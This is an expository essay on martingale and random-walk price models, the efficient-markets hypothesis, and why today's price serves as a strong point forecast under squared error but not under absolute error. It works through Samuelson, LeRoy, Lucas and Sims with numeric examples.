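# Martingale price models as a forecasting baseline, and the limits of the efficient-markets assumption

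## Martingales, random walks and efficient markets defined

A martingale price model assumes that a traded asset's possible future prices, weighted by their probabilities, average out to today's price, so its forecast for tomorrow is today's price. Lo (1997), in *A Nonrandom Walk Down Wall Street*, traces the idea to the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano, who wrote in 1565 that gamblers should play only on equal terms. A game is fair in this sense when a player's expected wealth after the next round equals the player's current wealth, and the model applies the same condition to prices. Forecasters use it as a default for shares, currencies and commodities, and as a benchmark for other forecasts. People often confuse it with the random walk and the efficient market, which overlap with it, but a price can satisfy one of the three and fail another.

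### The martingale condition

P(t) is the price of an asset at date t, such as a share's closing price on day t. The return from one day to the next is the proportional change, (P(t+1) − P(t)) / P(t). Researchers often use the log return instead, ln P(t+1) − ln P(t), because log returns add up across days. Fama's (1970) review *Efficient Capital Markets*, which set much of the field's vocabulary, treats the two as roughly equal for changes of less than fifteen per cent.

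The information set I(t) is everything the forecaster knows at date t. It always includes the price history up to P(t), and it may include company accounts, news or the weather in wheat country. The forecaster forgets nothing, so I(t+1) contains I(t). The conditional mean, E[P(t+1) | I(t)], is the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's price given that information. A price is a martingale with respect to I(t) if, at every date,

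E[P(t+1) | I(t)] = P(t).

This covers one day. The law of iterated expectations extends it to any number of days. Tomorrow's forecast will draw on more information than today's, but today nobody knows which way the new information will push it, and on average the pushes cancel. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is therefore today's forecast:

E[P(t+2) | I(t)] = E[ E[P(t+2) | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[P(t+1) | I(t)] = P(t).

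The first equality is the law itself, and the other two apply the martingale condition, first at t+1 and then at t. Repeating the step gives E[P(t+h) | I(t)] = P(t) for every horizon h. If a share trades at 50, the forecast is 50 for both tomorrow and a year from now, although the range of plausible prices is far wider a year from now.

A price with an expected change of zero can still be more likely to rise than to fall, although Lo infers from the zero expected change that the two are equally likely. For example, a price that rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 9 with probability 0.1 has an expected change of zero.

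A claim that a price is a martingale must specify the information set. Fama shows that a game that is fair given a large information set is also fair given any part of it. The reverse need not hold. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, points out that a price may be a martingale for someone who reads the newspapers but not for a dealer who sees private orders arriving.

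Most assets that people hold as investments should also have some drift, an expected change in price per unit of time. Shares are risky, and investors who dislike risk want a risk premium, meaning an extra expected return, for holding them. Lo goes further: a risk-averse investor would pay to avoid an asset whose price was a pure martingale. The version with a constant proportional drift μ is

E[P(t+1) | I(t)] = (1 + μ) P(t),

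and iterating it gives a forecast of (1 + μ)^h P(t) at horizon h. Over a day the difference is tiny. A drift of 7 per cent a year, spread over about 252 trading days, comes to roughly 0.027 per cent a day, or under three cents on a price of 100.

LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, builds the model on a constant expected return that includes dividends as well as price gains, so the drift in the quoted price is that return less the dividend yield. A looser version, the submartingale, requires only that the expected price be no lower than today's. Fama notes that even under this condition, no rule that uses only information in I(t) to switch between one share and cash, or to sell the share short, can have a higher expected profit than buying the share and keeping it.

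### How a random walk differs

A random walk model builds the price from steps, P(t+1) = P(t) + μ + ε(t+1), where μ is the drift and ε(t+1) is a surprise with a mean of zero. Economists use the name for three different conditions on the surprises, which Lo distinguishes by the kind of forecasting each rules out. The martingale condition falls between two of them in strength. The table covers the case with no drift, finite variances and an information set containing only past prices. In that case, each condition implies the ones below it.

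| Condition on the steps | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and identically distributed | Any influence of past steps, and any change in the odds over time | Extreme steps, if their odds never change |
| Independent | Any use of past steps to forecast later ones, chart-reading included | Larger steps at some dates than at others |
| Martingale | Any forecast of the direction of the mean from past prices | Forecasts of the size of the next step from past steps |
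| Uncorrelated | Linear forecasts, such as a regression on past steps | Non-linear forecasts of the mean |

The uncorrelated version does not rule out predictable steps. Fama gives a small counterexample in which every step is +1 or −1. Two fair coin flips set the first two steps, and the third is +1 if those two match and −1 if they differ. The first two steps together determine the third, even though any pair of the three has zero correlation and a regression of one step on another shows no relationship.

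A martingale restricts the mean of the next price, but the size of the move can still be predictable. In a different coin game, a fair coin decides each day whether the price goes up or down. The price moves by 1 on ordinary days and by 4 on announcement days, which are listed in a public calendar printed at the start of the year. From a price of 100, an ordinary day ends at 99 or 101 and an announcement day at 96 or 104. The mean is 100 either way, so the calendar helps forecast only the size of the move. The variance (the average squared move) is 1 on an ordinary day and 16 on an announcement day, so a five-day week with one announcement has a variance of 20, against 5 for a week without any.

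The steps in this game are independent, because the calendar is fixed and no coin depends on an earlier one, but they are not identically distributed. Suppose instead that the company makes an announcement whenever its price fell the day before. A fall today then makes tomorrow's move four times as large, so the steps are no longer independent either. The price is still a martingale because the coin is fair, but it is not a random walk in either of the two stronger senses. Fama reports a similar pattern in real share prices, where large daily changes tend to follow large daily changes, with signs that look random. He counts this as evidence against the random walk but not against market efficiency.

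The definition also depends on whether the steps are price changes or returns. If a share's returns all come from one distribution, its price changes cannot, because a 2 per cent return is a change of 2 at a price of 100 but 0.4 at a price of 20. Empirical work therefore usually applies the random walk to the logarithm of the price, even when the model is loosely described as one of "prices".

### What makes a market efficient

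Unlike the martingale and the random walk, which describe a series of numbers, efficiency describes how prices relate to information. Fama defines a market as efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* stresses that this is narrower than the everyday meaning of "efficient". The definition concerns what prices incorporate about future values, so a market could meet it while charging high fees.

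Fama concedes that the definition is too general to test by itself. A researcher must add a model of the return that investors normally require. Efficiency then means that actual returns minus these normal returns have a conditional mean of zero. Every test of efficiency therefore also tests the added model. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

Fama's three forms of efficiency differ only in the information set:

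- Weak form: past prices and returns.
- Semi-strong form: everything obviously public, such as earnings reports and stock splits.
- Strong form: all information relevant to the price, including what only insiders know.

A market that is efficient in the strong form must also be efficient in the other two because, as LeRoy explains, returns that nobody can predict from a large information set are also unpredictable from part of it. The converse does not hold, since traders might gain nothing from studying price charts while company directors profit from inside information. Fama called full efficiency an extreme null hypothesis and did not expect it to be literally true. The three forms were a way to find the level of information at which the hypothesis fails.

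Even in an efficient market, investors can forecast some things about a company, and they may see a dividend increase coming a year ahead. LeRoy points out that they will already have paid for it, so the price is high relative to current dividends and the increase brings no extra return when it arrives.

Efficiency does not require a martingale either. The normal return can change over time, and if it depends on recent returns, returns will be correlated even in a perfectly efficient market. Economists worked this out in the 1970s, and Lo summarises their result by saying that the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational pricing. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, also starts from the observation that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales.

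### Four claims that people confuse

Noguer i Alonso separates four statements that are often confused: that a market has no arbitrage, that its prices are martingales under some set of probabilities, that it is informationally efficient, and that nobody can make a profit after costs by trading on a signal. A hypothetical share shows how they differ. It costs 100 today, pays no dividend, and will be worth either 120 or 90 in a year. Cash earns no interest.

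An arbitrage is a trade that requires none of the trader's own money, cannot lose money and might make some. This share offers none, because a buyer could end up with 90. If the two outcomes were 120 and 101, anyone could borrow 100, buy the share, repay the loan and keep at least 1.

Where there is no arbitrage, the price is a martingale under some set of probabilities, called risk-neutral probabilities. For a share priced at 100 that will move to either 120 or 90, these are one third and two thirds, which give a mean of 100. Traders use them to price options and other contracts that depend on the share, but they need not match the real probabilities. If the two outcomes are in fact equally likely, the mean is 105 and the price has a drift of 5 per cent. The absence of arbitrage therefore does not prove that today's price is the best forecast, because it guarantees a martingale only under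 the risk-neutral probabilities.

Whether the market is efficient depends on that 5 per cent. If it is just what investors require for the risk, the price is right given what they know. Now let a news report raise the real chance of 120 from 0.5 to 0.6 while the price stays at 100. The mean becomes 108, three points more than the risk justifies, and the market is inefficient with respect to that report. There is still no arbitrage, since 90 remains possible. (Noguer i Alonso's own essay slips on this at one point, where it calls any harvestable drift unrelated to risk an arbitrage.)

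Finally, suppose that buying and later selling the share costs 4. This is more than the three extra points, so no one can profit from the report even though the price does not reflect it. Fama describes a similar result in real data, from tests of "filter" rules, which buy a share after it has risen by a set percentage from a low and sell it after it has fallen by the same percentage from a high. On the thirty shares of the Dow Jones index, small filters of 0.5 to 1.5 per cent beat buying and holding before commissions. But the rules traded so often that even a floor trader's clearing fees, about 0.1 per cent for each purchase and sale, eliminated the advantage.

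Fama thought departures that small hardly justified calling the market inefficient. That is a reasonable conclusion for an investor, but less so for a forecaster, because a pattern too weak to cover trading costs can still slightly reduce forecast error. The flat forecast depends on prices being a martingale under real-world probabilities, which neither the absence of arbitrage nor the absence of trading profits establishes.

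### From Bachelier to Fama

The evidence came well before the theory. Davis and Etheridge (2006), in *Louis Bachelier's Theory of Speculation*, recount that in the nineteenth century Jules Regnault likened speculation on the Paris exchange to a game of dice, and found that the spread of bond prices from 1825 to 1862 grew with the square root of time. Louis Bachelier's 1900 Sorbonne thesis started from the principle that a speculator's expectation is zero. Courtault, Kabanov and colleagues (2000), in *Louis Bachelier on the Centenary of Théorie de la Spéculation*, read this as a conditional expectation, which makes the price a martingale. Economists took no notice of the thesis for half a century. Meanwhile Alfred Cowles examined the forecasts of 45 professional agencies, some picking shares and some predicting the whole market, and published the discouraging results in *Can Stock Market Forecasters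 Forecast?* (1933). According to Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, Cowles and Herbert Jones reported predictable structure in share prices in 1937, although histories often credit them with showing that prices move at random. Only in 1960 did Cowles and Holbrook Working show that part of this structure came from the use of averaged prices. Maurice Kendall's 1953 study of weekly changes in nineteen British share indices, and in cotton and wheat prices, found so little pattern that Kendall imagined a "Demon of Chance" drawing each week's change. Around the same time the statistician Jimmie Savage sent economists postcards urging them to read Bachelier, and one reached Paul Samuelson. Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965) provided the missing theory by deriving the martingale property from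 a general model of price changes. Lo (2007), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, writes that Fama arrived at market efficiency independently, through the statistics of share prices and the dispute over whether charts could predict them. Fama's 1970 review then organised two decades of tests under the three information sets.

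## Why competition should make price changes unpredictable, and what the argument assumes

Samuelson's 1965 proof, which gave the martingale model its theory, takes only a few lines. If traders always price an asset at its expected payoff, and revise that expectation only when they learn something new, the expected price change is zero, even if the payoff follows an obvious pattern. Delcey reports in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that Samuelson probably had the model by the end of the 1950s but hesitated to publish something so simple. The mathematics is not in dispute, but the premises are harder to accept because they require traders to care only about average gains and to know the true odds.

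### Samuelson's proof

Samuelson wanted a property that competition would produce, and he did not think the random walk was one. If a monopolist sells at a fixed price to customers whose demand varies for many small, independent reasons, the quantity sold may well follow a random walk even though there is no competition.

The proof concerns a futures contract, an agreement to trade a commodity such as wheat on a set later date at a price fixed now. S(T) is the price of wheat for immediate delivery (the spot price) on the delivery date T, and F(t) is the futures price agreed on an earlier date t. Samuelson allows the spot price to follow any pattern, provided that traders know its probabilities. On the delivery date the contract is a purchase of wheat for immediate delivery, so F(T) = S(T). If the two prices differed, a trader could buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive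 one at no risk.

Before that date nobody knows S(T). Here Samuelson adds an axiom, that competition sets the futures price at the conditional mean of the spot price:

F(t) = E[S(T) | I(t)].

The same rule will set tomorrow's futures price using tomorrow's information. Since traders forget nothing, the law of iterated expectations applies:

E[F(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[S(T) | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[S(T) | I(t)] = F(t).

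The futures price is therefore a martingale. For example, suppose that a wheat contract has two months to run and the weather in the first month affects the harvest.

| First month | Probability | Harvest price (equal chances) | Futures price after the first month | Change from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.4 | 160 or 120 | 140 | +30 |
| Wet | 0.6 | 100 or 80 | 90 | −20 |

Today's futures price is 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 90 = 110. The average change over the first month is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 0. In the second month the price moves up or down by 20 after dry weather and by 10 after wet weather, again with a mean of zero. Traders can forecast the size of the second move, but not its direction.

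The spot price need not behave like this. Wheat for immediate delivery might cost 150 today because last year's crop has almost run out. Everyone expects the spot price to fall to about 110 by the harvest, but nobody can deliver the new crop early. A forecaster of the harvest price should therefore use the futures price of 110 rather than today's spot price.

The argument's weak point is its axiom that the futures price equals the expected spot price. If the contract traded at 100, a buyer would gain 10 on average, and Samuelson expects competing buyers to push the price up to 110. But a buyer at 100 loses 20 if the harvest price turns out to be 80. As Delcey notes, this is not strictly arbitrage, because the profit is uncertain. The price reaches 110 only if enough traders will take any bet with a positive average gain, however risky. *The "Speculative Efficiency" Hypothesis* states this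 assumption as an unlimited supply of speculative money at a forward price equal to the expected spot price. The proof also ignores the cost of gathering information and the limits on how much traders can borrow.

Samuelson cautioned that the result did not show that real markets work well, or that people who profit from speculation have done anything useful for society.

### Shares and the present-value formula

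A share has no delivery date and pays dividends. Samuelson (1973), in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly*, extended the theorem to shares by treating a share as a bundle of claims, one on each future dividend. If the market prices a share at the expected discounted value of those dividends, the share's returns have a constant mean, whatever known process generates the dividends.

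LeRoy shows that the argument also runs the other way. It starts from the assumption that the expected return, dividends included, is always ρ. With d(t+1) for next year's dividend, this means

P(t) = E[d(t+1) + P(t+1) | I(t)] / (1 + ρ).

Next year's price obeys the same equation, so it can be replaced by the dividend and price of the year after, discounted once more. After n − 1 replacements,

P(t) = E[d(t+1) | I(t)] / (1 + ρ) + … + E[d(t+n) | I(t)] / (1 + ρ)^n + E[P(t+n) | I(t)] / (1 + ρ)^n.

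If the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, the price equals the present value of all expected dividends. Conversely, if the price equals that present value at every date, splitting off the first dividend gives back the equation for a constant expected return.

Suppose a company will pay no dividend next year and 11 a year for ever after, and investors require a return of 10 per cent. A year from now the share will be worth 11 / 0.10 = 110, so today it is worth 110 / 1.10 = 100. The first year's return is 10 per cent, all from the rise in price. In later years the price stays at 110 and the dividend of 11 provides the 10 per cent return. Investors know about the dividend in advance, but it never produces an unusual return. The quoted price is not a martingale, because investors expect it to rise by 10 per cent in the first year and then stay constant.

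Only unexpected news changes the return. Suppose the company will announce a permanent dividend of either 13.2 or 8.8 at the end of the first year, with equal chances. The price will then be either 132 or 88. The average is still 110 and today's price is still 100, but the first year's return will be either 32 or −12 per cent.

LeRoy uses the equivalence to show that two views of share prices are compatible, though their holders long believed they disagreed. Wall Street analysts value shares by discounting expected cash flows, while academics say that nobody can forecast returns. Anyone who holds that expected returns are constant must also accept the present-value formula, unless they reject the condition on the last term. The two groups do disagree about how closely prices match present value. Analysts think prices fluctuate around it, which leaves underpriced shares to buy, while in the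 efficient-markets model prices exactly equal it.

The condition on the last term rules out speculative bubbles. Suppose that buyers pay 150 for the share worth 100 because they expect to sell it for 165 next year. The overpricing of 50 grows by 10 per cent a year, to 55, then 60.5, and so on. The return is 10 per cent every year, just as it would be without the bubble, so a test for predictable returns would not detect it. LeRoy, writing in 1990, thought such bubbles unlikely in American shares, because they would make dividends shrink steadily relative to prices and the data showed no such trend. The present-value formula also allows a separate test of whether prices vary more than dividends can justify.

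### Investors who dislike risk

LeRoy's 1973 paper *Risk Aversion and the Martingale Property of Stock Prices* examined what happens to the result when investors are risk-averse. The investors in its model know the probability distribution of a share's future earnings and can hold either the share or a safe asset with a constant return. They make no mistakes, but their attitude to risk affects the price.

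Competition can leave a predictable price change in place when buyers require a reward for bearing risk. For example, a claim might pay 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Everyone knows that the coin is fair, and cash earns no interest. The mean payoff is 50 but the claim sells for 45, so its price is expected to rise by 5, or about 11 per cent. Nobody pushes the price up to 50, because buyers at that price would bear the risk without any reward.

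The discount depends on when the claim pays as well as on how uncertain the payoff is. Suppose that heads brings good times and tails brings bad ones. A payment in bad times is worth more because people have less to spend, so the claim that pays 100 on tails, which is a form of insurance, sells for 55. The claim that pays 100 on heads sells for 45, since the two together always pay 100 and cost 100. Both claims have the same mean payoff and the same spread, but the heads claim has an expected gain of 11 per cent and the tails claim an expected loss of 9 per cent.

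Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, built this into a full model of an economy. All consumers are alike, and they own shares in productive units whose output varies at random. The output is perishable, so they must consume all of it each period, and share prices adjust until people are content to hold the existing shares. In equilibrium,

U′(c(t)) P(t) = β E[ U′(c(t+1)) (d(t+1) + P(t+1)) | I(t) ].

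U′(c) is marginal utility, meaning the value to the consumer of a little more consumption, and it falls as consumption rises. The factor β, which is less than one, reflects impatience. The left side is what the consumer gives up by buying one more share today, and the right side is what the consumer expects to gain from it. Dividing by U′(c(t)) gives a shorter form:

P(t) = E[ m(t+1) (d(t+1) + P(t+1)) | I(t) ], where m(t+1) = β U′(c(t+1)) / U′(c(t)).

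The weight m is high in bad times and low in good ones. In the coin example it is 0.9 for heads and 1.1 for tails, which gives a price of 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45.

These weights can make prices predictable even in a market where nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an economy has a single asset, which pays out the whole output as a dividend. Output is 90 or 110 each year with equal probability, regardless of the year before. If marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption and β is 10/11, Lucas's equation gives a price of ten times output. The price is 1,100 in a good year and 900 in a bad one, and the expected price for next year is always 1,000. A forecaster should therefore expect a fall of 9 per cent after a good year and a rise of 11 per cent after a bad one.

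People want to save part of a temporary windfall but cannot store the output, so they try to buy shares and push the price up until saving no longer looks attractive. The expected return, including the dividend, is zero after a good year and 22 per cent after a bad one. No investor wants to trade on this pattern, because buying shares in a bad year means giving up consumption when it is most valuable.

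Lucas found two special cases in which prices, corrected for dividends and impatience, are nearly martingales. In one, consumers do not mind risk, so marginal utility is constant. In the other, the economy has so many independent units of production that total output hardly varies. Lucas doubted that either case came close to reality, and concluded that tests of whether prices are martingales cannot alone show whether a market is efficient.

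That conclusion is logically right, but a forecaster of tomorrow's share price faces a much smaller risk premium than the one in the example above. The example describes a whole economy whose output swings by about 20 per cent from one year to the next, with nothing stored.

### Risk-neutral probabilities and the fundamental theorem

Risk-neutral probabilities make the coin claim a fair bet again. Multiplying each real probability by its weight gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for heads and 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 for tails. Under these adjusted probabilities, the mean payoff is 45, which is the price. Because the probabilities now include the effect of risk aversion, a trader can value the claim as if nobody minded risk.

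We can calculate the same numbers from the prices of the two claims, without knowing anything about the consumers. The claim on heads costs 45 and the claim on tails costs 55. Dividing by 100 gives 0.45 and 0.55, which are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do. The absence of arbitrage ensures this. If the claim on tails cost only 50, anyone could buy both claims for 95 and collect 100. If either claim cost nothing, anyone could get a chance of winning for free.

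The fundamental theorem of asset pricing extends this to markets with many assets and dates. It states that a market has no arbitrage if and only if there is a set of probabilities Q under which every discounted price is a martingale and the same events are possible as under the real-world probabilities P. Discounting means dividing by the value of a cash account that earns interest, and the prices must include any dividends. Noguer i Alonso notes that this version is exact when trading takes place at separate dates. Continuous trading requires a stronger condition, which also excludes sequences of trades that come ever closer to a free profit, and discounted prices are then only guaranteed to be "local" martingales under Q, a slightly weaker property.

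One half of the theorem, that a suitable Q rules out arbitrage, is easy to prove. If every discounted price is a martingale under Q, then any trading plan that starts with no money has a mean profit of zero under Q. An arbitrage is such a plan that never loses money and sometimes makes it. The profitable outcomes have positive probability under Q, so the mean profit would be positive, which is a contradiction. The proof of the other half, that the absence of arbitrage guarantees a suitable Q, generalises the argument about the two coin claims.

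The theorem does not imply that prices are martingales under the real-world probabilities P, because it uses P only to determine which events are possible. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the claim on heads still costs 45. Its mean payoff is 90, so buyers double their money on average. There is still no arbitrage, because a buyer loses everything one time in ten. The risk-neutral probabilities are still 0.45 and 0.55, and the same price is compatible with any real probability of heads above zero and below one. Delbaen and Schachermayer (1997), in *Non-Arbitrage and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, describe the theorem as allowing us to replace P with Q.

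The difference between the two sets of probabilities can be written in terms of the weights. When cash earns no interest, m has a mean of one, and the price of a payoff X is

price = E[m X] = E[X] + Cov(m, X).

For the claim on heads and a fair coin, the covariance between the payoff and the weights is −5, so the price is 50 − 5 = 45. Today's price equals the real-world mean only when the payoff is uncorrelated with the weights, as it would be if the coin had no connection with good or bad times. Most shares do well when the economy does, so their covariance with the weights is negative and their prices should drift upwards.

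### When the market has the odds wrong

Samuelson's argument also assumes that traders know the true probabilities. If the traders in the wheat example put the chance of a dry first month at 0.4 when it is really 0.5, the contract still costs 110, but its true mean is 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 90 = 115. Over many seasons, the price would rise by an average of 5 in the first month. The price would not drift in the second month, because by then everyone has seen the first month's weather and the traders' remaining odds are correct.

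The price is a martingale throughout under the traders' own probabilities, so they can't detect the mistake from their own calculations. They could learn of it only from past seasons. The first month's change is either +30 or −20, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 25, so they would need about a hundred harvests to distinguish that average from zero at the usual level of statistical confidence.

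Lucas is more optimistic about learning. In the model, people start with an arbitrary rule for valuing their shares, trade on it, see how much satisfaction the shares bring, and revise the rule. Repeating this leads prices to the equilibrium with correct beliefs, even if nobody understands the theory. But the argument leaves out much of the difficulty, because it assumes that everyone is wrong in the same way and that households are good at learning from scattered experience. It also sets aside the problem of learning the odds of the underlying events. Lucas regarded that problem as already well understood, but the mistake in the wheat example is about those odds. The argument also requires a reasonably stable environment, and in few markets do the odds stay the same for a hundred seasons.

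Wrong beliefs can also produce the same price as risk aversion. The claim on heads could cost 45 because people dislike risk and know that the coin is fair, or because they don't mind risk but believe that the probability of heads is 0.45. If the coin is fair, the price has the same upward drift of 11 per cent in both cases, but people have made a mistake only in the second. This is a simple example of the joint hypothesis problem, because an observer cannot tell from the price or the average gain which explanation is correct.

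Traders may also hold different beliefs. Samuelson accepted in 1973 that a few investors with better information or better methods could earn above-average gains in a market that looked random to everyone else. For those few, the price is not a martingale. A forecaster who relies on the flat forecast therefore needs to believe only that they cannot identify the market's errors, not that the market is right.

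### Sims's theorem on short intervals

If risk aversion breaks the proof, it may seem lucky that the flat forecast works as well as it does. Sims gave a reason in 1980. The theorem compares the surprise in a price change with the whole change, over an interval of length v:

Var( P(t+v) − E[P(t+v) | I(t)] ) / Var( P(t+v) − P(t) ) → 1 as v → 0.

As the interval shrinks, almost all of the variance in price changes comes from surprises, even when investors dislike risk.

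This is because news and expected returns build up at different rates. Pieces of news are unrelated to one another, so the variance they add to the price change is proportional to the interval length v. An expected return builds up steadily, so its contribution to the price change is proportional to v, and the variance of that contribution is proportional to v². Halving the interval halves the variance from news but cuts the variance from expected returns to a quarter.

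For example, suppose that news gives a share's return a standard deviation of 20 per cent over a year. Suppose also that its expected annual return varies over time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but stays constant within each interval. Over v years, news contributes a variance of 0.04v and the changing expected return contributes 0.01v², so the predictable fraction of the total variance is v / (v + 4). This is 20 per cent over a year, 2 per cent over a month and 0.1 per cent over a trading day. Even this much variation in expected returns would therefore barely improve a daily forecast.

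Sims's result depends on several conditions:

- Short-term interest rates have a finite variance, so the discount factor changes smoothly.
- The asset's income accrues gradually. Sims leaves out lump-sum coupons on fixed dates, although the theory could be extended to them.
- News arrives at a steady rate over short intervals. If it stopped for a while, only the predictable part of the price change would remain.
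- The market has no trading costs, sticky prices or monopoly power, and people can trade a wide range of claims on future events without creating arbitrage.

The theorem also requires that the model used to test it not rule out anything that market participants treat as possible. Sims imagines a security that pays only if a certain invention works. It may have a positive price for some time, even though a thorough engineer could show that the invention is bound to fail. The later fall in price would not surprise that engineer. Sims does not require the market's probabilities to be correct, but in practice researchers must not assume that they know more than market participants do.

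The predictable part of price changes should be negligible over short intervals, so a large one suggests a friction or a mistake. Tests of the martingale property therefore have some of the value that Lucas said they lacked. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* uses the same reasoning to separate investor overreaction from rational changes in expected returns, which should hardly matter over short periods.

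Passing such a test proves much less because, as Sims points out, any smooth weighted average of expected future values passes it, even if the weights are not the ones rational investors would use. A market that discounted dividends at a badly wrong rate could still have almost unpredictable daily price changes.

A small predictable part can also be statistically significant. Shorter intervals reduce the share of the variance that a forecaster can explain, but they provide more observations over the same span of history. In the example above, thirty years of data contain 360 months or about 7,560 trading days. A perfect measure of the expected return would explain 2 per cent of the variance in the monthly data and 0.1 per cent in the daily data. Multiplying each share by its number of observations gives about 7.5. This product is roughly the square of the t-statistic, the usual measure of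 significance, so the t-statistic is about 2.7 for both monthly and daily data.

The theorem does not support a flat forecast over long horizons, because its argument for unpredictability weakens as the interval grows. Sims illustrates this with interest rates, to which a second version of the theorem applies. He shows that a bond's rate comes arbitrarily close to a martingale only as the interval between observations shrinks, not as the bond's term lengthens. Economists had often supposed that long-term rates should be closer to martingales than short-term ones.

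Sims used monthly averages of the rate on three-month US Treasury bills and an index of American share prices, from 1949 to 1979. Past share prices were statistically significant in the model, but adding them cut the standard error of a one-month forecast of the bill rate by only 5 per cent. A shock to share prices had little effect on the forecast for the bill rate at first but a large effect eventually. A shock to the bill rate itself had a sharp immediate effect but did not dominate the forecast later.

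## Why today's price is a strong point forecast

The martingale condition sets the average of the possible future prices equal to today's price, but a forecaster could instead report the median or draw a path that looks like a real price chart. Today's price is the best forecast if forecasts are judged by squared error and the drift is small enough to ignore. Over days and weeks, both conditions usually hold closely enough that today's price is hard to beat, but over years the departures from them matter a great deal.

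### Squared error and the conditional mean

Suppose a forecaster announces x for a future price Y, and let m be the conditional mean E[Y | I(t)]. Splitting the error Y − x into Y − m and m − x gives

E[(Y − x)² | I(t)] = E[(Y − m)² | I(t)] + 2(m − x) E[Y − m | I(t)] + (m − x)².

The middle term is zero because Y − m has a conditional mean of zero. The expected squared error is therefore the conditional variance of Y plus the squared distance between the forecast x and the conditional mean m. The choice of x affects only the squared distance, so the best forecast is x = m. If a share price is a martingale, stands at 50 today and has daily moves with a standard deviation of 1, then forecasting 50 for tomorrow gives an expected squared error of 1, while forecasting 50.5 gives 1.25.

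Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, applies this result to a whole path of future prices. The score is the sum of the squared errors at H future dates, so the forecaster can minimise each date's error separately, and the best path is the conditional mean at each date. For a martingale, this is today's price repeated H times. A martingale is still a martingale when the forecaster sees only its recent prices, so a model given only the last few hundred prices should also forecast a flat line.

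Duke University's *Random walk model* shows a forecast for the dollar price of the euro, based on 4,006 daily observations from 1999 to 2014. The forecast is a horizontal line from the last observed rate, with an error band that widens with the square root of the horizon. The standard error is about 0.008 dollars after one day and 0.08 after a hundred. The line is flat, even though real prices keep moving, because it averages all the paths the rate might take, and their ups and downs cancel.

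If a forecaster drew one of those paths at random and used it as the forecast, the chart would look more realistic, but the expected squared error would be twice that of forecasting today's price. The drawn path typically moves as far from today's price as the real one does, but independently of it, so the variances of the two moves add.

Charts can also make the flat forecast look better than it is. Its one-day-ahead predictions are the actual prices shifted by one day, so the fit looks almost perfect at first glance, but a close match on such a chart is not evidence of skill.

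Squared error is not the only measure that favours the mean. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, describes a whole family of them. For any convex function φ, the score

S(x, Y) = φ(Y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(Y − x)

has its lowest expected value when x is the mean of Y. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Choosing φ(x) = −ln x gives Y/x − ln(Y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the price to the forecast, so it penalises a 10 per cent miss equally at a price of 20 and at a price of 2,000. The flat forecast is the best forecast of a martingale under every score in the family.

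### Absolute error and the median

Absolute error does not belong to that family. Raising a forecast by a penny increases the absolute error by a penny if the price ends up below the forecast, and reduces it by a penny if the price ends up above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error until the forecast reaches the median, where the price is equally likely to end up above or below it.

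In an earlier example, a price rises by 1 with probability 0.9 and falls by 9 with probability 0.1, so its mean change is zero and its median change is +1.

| Forecast of the change | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 9 | 1.8 |
| +1 (the median) | 10 | 1.0 |

A forecaster judged on absolute error should predict a rise every day and would easily beat the flat forecast. The price would still be a martingale, so nobody could make money on average from the prediction.

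The difference has a simple formula when log returns are normal. Suppose that the log return over some period has mean a and variance σ². Half of the possible log returns lie below a, so the median future price is P(t) exp(a). The mean is higher, because the exponential function stretches gains more than losses: a log return of +0.5 multiplies the price by 1.65 and one of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.61, for an average of 1.13. The exact mean is P(t) exp(a + σ²/2), a formula that Jacquier (2013) applies to returns compounded over many years. If the price is a martingale, this mean must equal P(t). Then a = −σ²/2, and the median future price is

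P(t) exp(−σ²/2).

With a volatility of 16 per cent a year, the median lies only 0.005 per cent below today's price after one day. The variance grows with the horizon, so the gap reaches 1.3 per cent after a year and 12 per cent after ten years. For an asset with a volatility of 60 per cent, the gap is 16 per cent after one year. Most buyers of such an asset would lose money even though the average gain would be zero.

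A forecaster who works with logarithms can also mistake the median for the mean. The forecast of ln P(t+1) with the lowest expected squared error is ln P(t) − σ²/2, and exponentiating it gives the median price rather than the mean.

Upward drift can put a flat forecast below both the mean and the median of the future price. For example, if the expected price grows at a continuous rate of 6 per cent a year and annual volatility is 16 per cent, the median grows at 6 − 1.3 = 4.7 per cent a year, where 1.3 per cent is half the annual variance.

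For daily returns on large shares, the choice between mean and median matters little. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) use a forecast of zero return as the benchmark for five American shares. They justify it under squared error by the martingale hypothesis, and under absolute error by the median daily return being close to zero. These assumptions are separate, because a price with a 0.9 chance of rising can be a martingale even though its median return is above zero.

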